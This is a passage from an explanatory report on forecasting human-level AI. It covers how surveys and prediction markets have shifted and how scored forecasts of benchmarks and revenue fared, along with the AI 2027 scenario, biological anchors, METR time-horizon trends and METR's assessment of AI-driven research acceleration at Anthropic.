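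Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that the shift towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models is a stronger signal because the methods are independent. The methods use separate calculations but mostly the same evidence. Survey respondents, Metaculus users and modelers all saw the same systems released, and many of them read one another's forecasts. Their agreement shows that recent progress impressed nearly everyone who follows AI, but it supports any particular year much less than the same number of forecasts from people with different information would.

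The disagreement is more informative. When AI Impacts asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years. The respondents had all recently published research in the same field. If the available evidence were enough to date HLMI even roughly, people who know it this well would not disagree by four decades. One of them may have a much better method than the others, but outsiders cannot yet tell which one.

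Drift is harder to interpret. A forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because anyone who expects to move a date earlier next year already has a reason to move it today. Three successive AI Impacts surveys each gave an earlier date for HLMI than the one before. Researchers may keep reacting too little to news, in which case their next date will probably be earlier again. But the pattern could also be chance. If each move were equally likely to go either way, three moves would all go in the same direction one time in four, and the first move was only one year.

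Extrapolating the drift gives absurd results. From October 2023 to December 2024, the expected date of HLMI moved five years earlier. If it kept moving at that rate, it would match the current date in early 2028, and researchers would then be saying that HLMI had a 50% chance of having already arrived. The same extrapolation in 2019 from the answers of Zhang and colleagues' 49 researchers would have implied that HLMI would never arrive, because the date was moving away by about four years for every year that passed.

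## Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can score a forecast of human-level AI yet, but forecasters have predicted many nearer events, such as benchmark scores, company revenue and a gold medal in mathematics. Enough of these predictions have come due to show how forecasters tend to go wrong and how well they judge their own uncertainty.

### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus. It offered prizes and had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked whether the crowd had expected faster or slower progress than occurred. For each question, he looked at where the answer fell within the crowd's probability distribution. If a crowd leans neither way, about a tenth of the answers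 should fall in each tenth of its distributions. Across all the questions, Prieto found no evidence that the crowd leaned either way.

This was partly because the crowd's errors cancelled out. It underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of new research papers. Its forecasts were also not very accurate, averaging 0.70 on a scale where spreading probability evenly over the possible answers scores 0, compared with 2.17 for similar questions across the site. When the true answer was below the crowd's median, it was more likely to fall in the bottom tenth of the distribution than between the bottom tenth and the median. If the crowd were well calibrated, answers would fall in the bottom tenth only a quarter as often as in the range above it, so its distributions were too narrow on the low side.

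Forecasters made larger errors about language and mathematics. In mid-2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted scores on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition problems for the best American high-school students. The blog Planned Obsolescence gives the results.

| Benchmark | Best score before the contest | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
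| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |

The superforecasters thought a score above 20% on MATH was extremely unlikely, and Steinhardt had expected even less progress than they did. In 2022 he made new forecasts for July 2023, and the true scores fell close to the middle of his distributions, at the 41st and 66th percentiles. He had apparently corrected most of his error after one year of feedback.

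Superforecasters were slower to correct their forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, according to Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts on AI 8.6%. Across this result and three benchmark scores, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. All four outcomes depended on progress in language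 models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

In the same tournament, however, forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and climate experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. So neither group was consistently cautious about technology. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

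AI Impacts' surveys provide a longer test. In 2016 AI researchers estimated when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. In the June 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander counted six tasks that AI had done earlier than the median forecast and six on which it was late. Language and programming mostly came early, while games and robotics came late. Researchers had expected AI to beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, but it had done neither.

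The 2022 survey looks much worse. By Alexander's count, nine tasks had arrived earlier than the new group expected and none had arrived later. However, the group's median date for every task was 2024 or later, so a check in June 2023 could find only early arrivals. Eight of the nine arrived before the date by which the group had given them a 10% chance of arriving, which is better evidence of a mistake. If the group were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks would ever arrive that early. AI could already do some of the tasks when the survey took place. ChatGPT did five others three months later, although the group had expected those to take four to ten years.

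Alexander suspects that many people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable rather than a date. Someone who always says "six years" would answer 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. Between the two surveys, the predicted dates for the 32 tasks moved later by a median of three years, about halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away. If Alexander is right, the good result in 2016 was partly luck.

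### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. They were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
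| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents expected fast progress, and their benchmark forecasts were fairly good. Forecasting the benchmarks was a little easier than the starting values suggest, because OpenAI had announced o3 around the time of the survey, and that model had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 72%. The starting figure for revenue was also out of date, but that does not explain the error in the revenue forecast. Tripling the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19.2 billion.

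The Forecasting Research Institute's broader panel expected slower progress. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

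Todd instead gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025. The benchmark's problems change over time, which may explain the difference. A reader commented on the institute's post that GPT-5.2 solved 5 of 15 problems. If so, solving three more would have raised its score to 53%. With so few problems, a model that scored 33% could easily have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. Both published scores are far above the forecast of 14%, but neither precisely measures how much the panel underestimated progress.

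The panel's error on the 80% time horizon is less clear. When its survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the panel's median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published its estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Todd, who forecast 6 hours, describes this as the year's expected progress arriving in April, but the estimate was still slightly below the expert and superforecaster medians. The question remains open until the end of December.

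Todd's scorecard contains clearer cases. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters thought that people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but they used it for 5.7%. For three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his interval, and the other two forecasts were much too slow.

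Todd judges that the public did about as badly as superforecasters. He thinks readers would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. He gives two reasons for his own mistakes. He did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On the curve that many benchmarks follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so he should have expected low scores to rise quickly.

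The scorecard overstates the share of errors that are underestimates because it was made in October, before the forecasts for December 2026 come due. A forecast that was too low can be proved wrong as soon as AI passes it, but one that was too high can't be proved wrong until December. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, for example, may yet prove too high.

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. This is the most dramatic of the results and the least certain, because mathematicians have not yet validated the proof. Todd thinks validation could take several years. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially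 help to solve one by 2040. If mathematicians find a serious error in the proof, Todd's forecast will still be open.

OpenAI also claims to have solved hundreds of other open problems. If enough of those proofs hold up, AI can prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, a task forecast for 2066 in the 2016 survey and for 2037 in the 2022 survey. Even without the Navier-Stokes proof, the Olympiad medal and the FrontierMath scores support the view that forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

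### A scenario that ran too fast

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each measurable quantity was progressing as a percentage of the scenario's pace. They estimated the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026 and revised this to about 75% in July with more data.

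The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would be 85% by the middle of 2025, but it was actually 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October rather than in June, the forecast month. Lifland and Kokotajlo also reduced their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up AI research in early 2025, which left that measure well behind schedule. Revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion.

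They were grading their own work, and the overall figure depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging individual predictions gives 75% of the predicted pace, while averaging categories of predictions gives about 58% to 66%. The time horizon was advancing at 104% of the pace they had intended to predict but only 66% of the pace on the graph they published, which contained an error. Every overall figure is below 100%, so the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. But at 75% of the predicted pace, something scheduled to take 18 months takes 24, a much smaller error than the panel made on FrontierMath. Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate recent forecasts.

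### Predictions that came too early

Some well-known forecasts were too early by much more than six months. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would read scans better than they could within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none that year. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is now forecasting the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide in 2027 and 2030, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

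Company leaders have also missed more recent dates. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. It was not doing so by September, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026). AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss, along with Hinton's prediction, Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only success among its five settled forecasts is the Olympiad gold medal. The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate can't be compared with the results of a survey.

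The grade can also depend on the wording. The ledger counts Altman's prediction about agents as a failure. *AI 2027* said that in 2025 coding agents would begin to transform their professions while personal assistants struggled to find users, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged this fairly accurate. They cite Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. The two grades are consistent because Altman's phrase "join the workforce" suggests a change across many occupations, and the success they cite is in coding.

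AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. This counts against anyone who predicted mass unemployment by now, but Todd reports that most forecasters expected no large effects so soon, and he agreed with them.

### Do benchmarks fall early and work change late?

A common explanation for this record is that forecasters expect too little progress on benchmarks and too much change in the world. Prieto's results fit this explanation, since the crowd underestimated benchmarks and overestimated most other measures. Radiology fits it too, because a program can match doctors on a set of scans long before a hospital can do without radiologists, who also handle unusual cases, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for mistakes.

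But there are important exceptions on both sides. Revenue is a real-world measure, and respondents to both surveys underestimated it. Even those who expected rapid progress underestimated it by almost half in 2025. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons, which it did. On the other side, scores on SWE-bench rose more slowly than forecast, and *Angry Birds* is as neatly defined as any benchmark. Prieto doubted that his non-benchmark measures had much to do with AI. The computing question was about a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines.

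Forecasters underestimated what language models could do with text, code and mathematics, and how quickly customers would pay for it over the internet. They expected too much of AI where it had to act in the physical world or replace a whole job. AI revenue can grow quickly without visibly affecting GDP because it started so low. Even $100 billion a year is less than a thousandth of world output.

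This distinction also applies to the targets in forecasts of human-level AI. A superhuman AI researcher would work with code and experiments on computers, so the recent underestimates are more relevant to forecasting its arrival. Lifland and Kokotajlo's low grade for research speedup is a reason for caution, however. Full automation of labor includes surgery and driving, where most of the large errors were overestimates.

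### What the record says about a distant date

Most of the scored forecasts were for events less than five years away, while the latest AI Impacts date for HLMI is 16 years away. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and commissioned a study of old ones. He found it hard to learn much from them.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast was that automation would advance by 2000 from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check. One gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the available sources disagreed on the figure. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, as with the early predictions of AI.

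An accurate forecast may not show skill. Anyone could have predicted that the world's population would exceed five billion in ten years, so a good score is weak evidence of skill unless a simple method would have done worse on the same question. Muehlhauser found that such comparisons were usually impossible. Many forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody planned to check. When some forecasters did better than others, the studies could rarely show why, and it was unclear whether the lessons applied to other kinds of questions.

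Recent AI tournaments fix several of these problems by using exact questions, probabilities, scores and simple formulas for comparison. But a ten-year forecast still takes ten years to come due. In Tetlock's later research, most questions ran for only one to six months, and the "long-term" results he published in 2005 mostly covered three to five years. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million forecasts on four platforms, which found good calibration overall but consistent errors in some highly consequential areas. A site that is well calibrated overall may therefore be poorly calibrated on AI.

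So far, accuracy on short-term forecasts has not shown whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people's accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. In the survey about 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that people who expect the same rapid rise in benchmark scores can disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, because some of them think benchmarks measure only a small part of what it requires.

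### Moving the date or widening the interval

The founders of AI underestimated how hard human-level AI would be, and a forecaster might respond by moving today's dates later. One reason is that FrontierMath and Olympiad medals are only steps towards human-level AI, while the founders were predicting something close to human-level AI itself. Another is that difficulties tend to appear late. Driverless cars could handle ordinary roads years before they could handle nearly everything that happens on them, and human-level AI may similarly depend on abilities that no current benchmark tests. Forecasters could then learn little about the hardest remaining part from early successes on benchmarks.

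The first objection is that until human-level AI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can fail, a selection effect that also skewed Armstrong and Sotala's collection. The list of failed dates therefore shows that some people were too optimistic, but not whether forecasters as a whole were.

Present forecasters know that the founders of AI expected human-level AI too early, and many have already moved their own dates later because of it. A reader who moves those dates later again counts the same evidence twice. The reader would also be correcting different people for the founders' mistake, when the AI researchers and superforecasters of the last five years have mostly underestimated progress.

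The recent record doesn't justify moving every forecast date earlier. It covers only a few years, most of its surprises come from language models, and checking forecasts before their deadlines exaggerates how many underestimated the pace of progress. The largest recent errors were in forecasts about benchmarks, and part of the disagreement over human-level AI is about what benchmark results mean.

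The two corrections give very different dates. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 has a median date of 2041, a wait of 15 years. Good's wait has already lasted 3.35 times as long as he predicted, and the same factor would move the date to roughly 2076. Todd expected AI to need about five years to nearly complete FrontierMath, and it took little more than one. A factor of a quarter would move the date to roughly 2030. Two cases can't establish the right factor, but the choice between them changes the date by about 46 years.

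Both failures support a wider interval. A forecaster could state uncertainty as Good did, by multiplying or dividing the wait by some factor, and treat that factor as one standard deviation.

| Factor | Chance of arrival within 5 years | Chance of a wait longer than 45 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 6% |
| 3.5 | 19% | 19% |

The median is 2041 in both rows. Widening the interval triples the chance of a very long wait, as the founders' experience suggests it should, but it also triples the chance that human-level AI arrives by 2031. People who say "forecasts of AI are unreliable, so it is probably far away" overlook the higher chance of an early arrival. Alexander warns against both this mistake and the opposite one, which is to say that forecasters are always surprised, so AI must be very near.

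The best direct evidence for widening forecasts is that forecasters' intervals have been too narrow, whether they predicted too early or too late. Eight tasks from the 2022 survey arrived before their 10% dates, and when the Metaculus crowd was too optimistic, it was often far too optimistic. A prediction of "2028 or 2029" needs a lot of widening, but the AI Impacts distribution from 2023 is already so wide that it needs little or none.

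Adjusting a forecast date is reasonable when the same kind of forecaster has made the same kind of error on similar questions. For example, several company leaders' promises for the next six months have come due, and Todd's rule of allowing up to 18 months fits them fairly well. Superforecasters' predictions of next year's benchmark scores probably need correcting towards faster progress, at least until new results show that superforecasters have adjusted. There is no such correction for forecasts of human-level AI itself, because nobody knows yet how far any of them was from the true date.

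## Trend extrapolations and models, and how far their dates move

Readers can check how a model's date was derived, whereas survey respondents rarely explain theirs. The forecaster chooses a quantity that has grown steadily, estimates its growth rate, and decides what level of it would count as human-level AI. If the quantity doubles at regular intervals, the wait is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the time each one takes. For example, a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which would take about five years at six months each.

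Records of past progress help forecasters estimate the growth rate much more than the level needed for human-level AI, because no system has undisputedly reached that level.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra built the best-known early model of this kind for Open Philanthropy in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020). Her target was AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute developers would need to train such a system and when one of them could afford that much.

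Cotra based her estimates on biology. She judged that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. A 32-year-old has lived for roughly a billion seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. Evolution took about 10⁴¹, counting the activity of every nervous system since the first ones appeared. Most of her other estimates fell in between. These were for a neural network about as powerful as the brain, and they varied with how long the network would have to wait to find out whether an action had worked. She gave the lifetime estimate a weight of 5%, evolution 10% and the neural networks 65% in total.

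Cotra then assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double about every two years until it became a noticeable share of the economy. While all three trends last, the compute available for that run, adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold roughly every two and a half years. The lifetime and evolution estimates differ by a factor of 10^17, so the choice between them moves the date by more than 40 years. Her median was about 2050, and she considered 2040 plausible under more aggressive assumptions and 2080 under more cautious ones.

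The main objection is that the inputs are so far apart that the date depends on how they are weighted, which is a matter of judgement. Yudkowsky went further in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), arguing that the computation in a brain or in evolution is no useful guide to what a machine with a different design would need. In 1988, Moravec had used the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Cotra at least acknowledged the problem by giving a wide distribution, and she was right that compute would drive much of the progress. But by 2023 developers had passed the raw lifetime figure of 10²⁴ without producing human-level AI.

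In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040. One of her main reasons was that she now had a less demanding target in mind, because an AI that could automate AI research might be enough to bring about the remaining advances. Changing the target can therefore move a date by years even if every trend continues as expected.

### How errors grow with the length of a forecast

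The growth rate is uncertain too. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2016) used historical costs for 53 technologies to measure how far trend forecasts miss. They repeatedly picked a past date, fitted a trend to the data available by then, and compared the forecast with later costs. They modeled each technology's cost as a steady exponential trend with random shocks. In this model shocks are permanent, so after a bad year progress continues from the higher cost and doesn't return to its old path.

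Two kinds of error build up in a trend forecast. Future shocks partly cancel out, so their combined effect grows with the square root of the number of years ahead. The trend is also estimated from a limited record, and any mistake in its slope causes an error that grows in proportion to the number of years ahead. In the simplest version of the model, a forecast τ years ahead from m years of data has a typical error of √(τ + τ²/m) times the size of a typical yearly shock.

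| Years ahead | Typical error with 6 years of data | Typical error with 2 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 shocks | 1.2 shocks |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| 24 | 11.0 | 17.7 |

Farmer and Lafond found that shocks in successive years tend to resemble each other, which makes the actual forecast errors even larger. But the errors were regular enough that forecasters can give a well-calibrated interval for, say, future solar panel prices.

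Forecasters of AI have to choose how far back their data should go. If progress became faster in 2024, the older data describe a trend that has ended, but two years of newer data give a much less certain slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by fitting several curves to each of four measures of AI capability and checking how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. That supports using the faster recent rate for now, but it doesn't show whether the rate will stay the same, keep rising or fall back. A forecaster in 2022 would have seen no sign of the coming acceleration in the data.

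### Extending the time horizon

METR designed the time horizon to measure AI progress on a single scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that ordinary benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because their questions are too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from programming steps that take a person one to 30 seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours, and measured difficulty by the time a person needs. For each model, METR fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success and reads the horizon from that curve.

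In 2025 METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Several later estimates are close to four months. In the spring of 2026, an early version of Mythos reached a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, 125 times as long, so getting from 16 hours to a work-year would take about seven doublings.

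| 50% horizon required | Doublings from 16 hours | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 0.8 years | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 100 work-years | 13.6 | 3.3 years | 4.5 years | 7.9 years |

The dates in this table run from early 2027 to 2034. Large research programmes can take 100 work-years of labor, and a horizon of that length is only 6.6 doublings longer than a horizon of one work-year. Because the horizon grows so fast, even a hundredfold disagreement about the target moves the date by only a few years. This makes the forecast look more robust than it is, because every entry assumes that the doublings continue at a fixed rate far beyond any task METR has tested.

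The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. METR's first estimate of the task length Claude Opus 4.5 could handle was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The gap is more than three doublings, or over a year if each doubling takes four months. METR's range for the model extended above 20 hours, but METR thought the upper end was probably noise because it had few long tasks to test with.

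This problem has grown since then. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is the starting point in the table. If the true horizon in the spring was already 32 hours, every date moves earlier by one doubling time. Testing longer tasks is slow and expensive because someone has to measure how long each one takes a skilled person.

### Test tasks and real work

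The tasks in METR's collection have clear instructions and results that a computer can usually check, but work inside a company often has neither. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools the AI used. The horizons predicted from benchmark scores were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

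Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR would count as two and a half hours could appear in a company's records as 15 minutes. This difference in measurement still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

A constant gap would delay the forecast by a fixed amount. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling the real horizon would trail the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. That would be a more serious problem for the forecast, because adding a fixed delay would not correct it.

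However, four months is a short period, and the mix of tasks may have changed during it. Researchers who learn that a model can handle easy requests start giving it vaguer and harder ones, which lowers the success rate even as the model improves. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem but leaves out messy work. Until someone tests successive models on the same realistic tasks, company records are better evidence of what AI can do at work today than of how fast it is improving.

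### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures forecasters use the time horizon as one part of a larger model, in which AI also speeds up AI research. The scenario *AI 2027* came with an early version of the model in April 2025. Two months later, a physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It mainly criticized a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

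Suppose the horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The intervals add up to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. It reaches a thousand times its present length in about 29 months and a million times in about 40. The date therefore depends heavily on the 10% assumption and hardly at all on which horizon counts as human-level.

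The forecasters have a reason to expect each doubling to take less time than the last. A person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings may be easier, and an AI that matched people at long projects would in a sense have no upper limit on the length of project it could handle. This is a reason to expect the curve to bend at some point, but it doesn't establish that each doubling should take 10% less time rather than 3%, or that the bend has already begun.

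A new version followed at the end of December 2025. It has three stages: AI automates coding, then gains research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), and then improves itself mostly without human help. *AI 2027* was a scenario of the most likely path, and its writers' median forecasts were already later than 2027 when they published it. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described the December results as a delay of about three years, with superintelligence in 2034. The three-year figure exaggerates the change because it compares the date in a scenario with the median of a distribution.

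The later revisions are easier to follow if the milestones are kept distinct. The Automated Coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It normally comes before the superhuman AI researcher.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| About New Year 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
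| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Before METR's report on Anthropic | superhuman AI researcher | by the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) listed the reasons for the move in April. METR had published new time horizons, and several new models had kept up with the fast trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Over ten doublings, the change from 5.5 to 4 brings the forecast forward by 15 months. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, so he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

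The forecasters took the doubling time from measurements but set the required horizon by judgement, and someone with the same data could have kept it at three years or doubled it. They are open about this and let visitors to their website enter their own values. They also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated research was close. That is reasonable, but it makes the dates depend partly on the same opinions found in surveys and in statements by company leaders.

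Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential AI forecasting models as thoroughly as scientists test climate models, by challenging the main assumptions, varying the inputs and comparing predictions with results. titotal's critique did some of this, but it was one person's unpaid work.

### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside evidence so far of how much AI already speeds up AI research, which forecasters had long wanted to know. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times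 as fast.

The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

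METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation at the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.6.

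The estimate is sensitive to a few data points. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 had given a speedup of at least 1.5 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

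That drop to 1.4 matters for timelines because the date of human-level AI depends on the most advanced models from any company. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A company can catch up very quickly without bringing that date any closer. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary growth afterwards look like a speedup.

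Staff report larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which employees who used the strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure from a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

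The poll and the benchmark estimate are also hard to reconcile. If 12 times the productivity had produced only 1.7 times the progress, each doubling of productivity would speed up progress by 16%. Either the employees overestimated their gains or something other than their labor limits progress.

METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) instead started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output if the code was as good and as concise as before. Other people at METR disagreed with his assumptions. AI-written code may be longer for the same job, and even a correct estimate of a researcher's output would not measure progress, which also depends on compute for experiments. For example, if progress grew with the square root of research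 labor, speeding it up by a factor of 1.7 would take 2.9 times as much labor.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that material was missing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports critics' concern that METR depends on the company's cooperation for its access. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and the report does not obviously favor Anthropic, since its findings are unwelcome to anyone hoping for slow progress. But readers must rely largely on METR's judgement about whether the estimate should be 1.3 or 3, and METR's own researchers did not fully agree.

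### How forecasters responded

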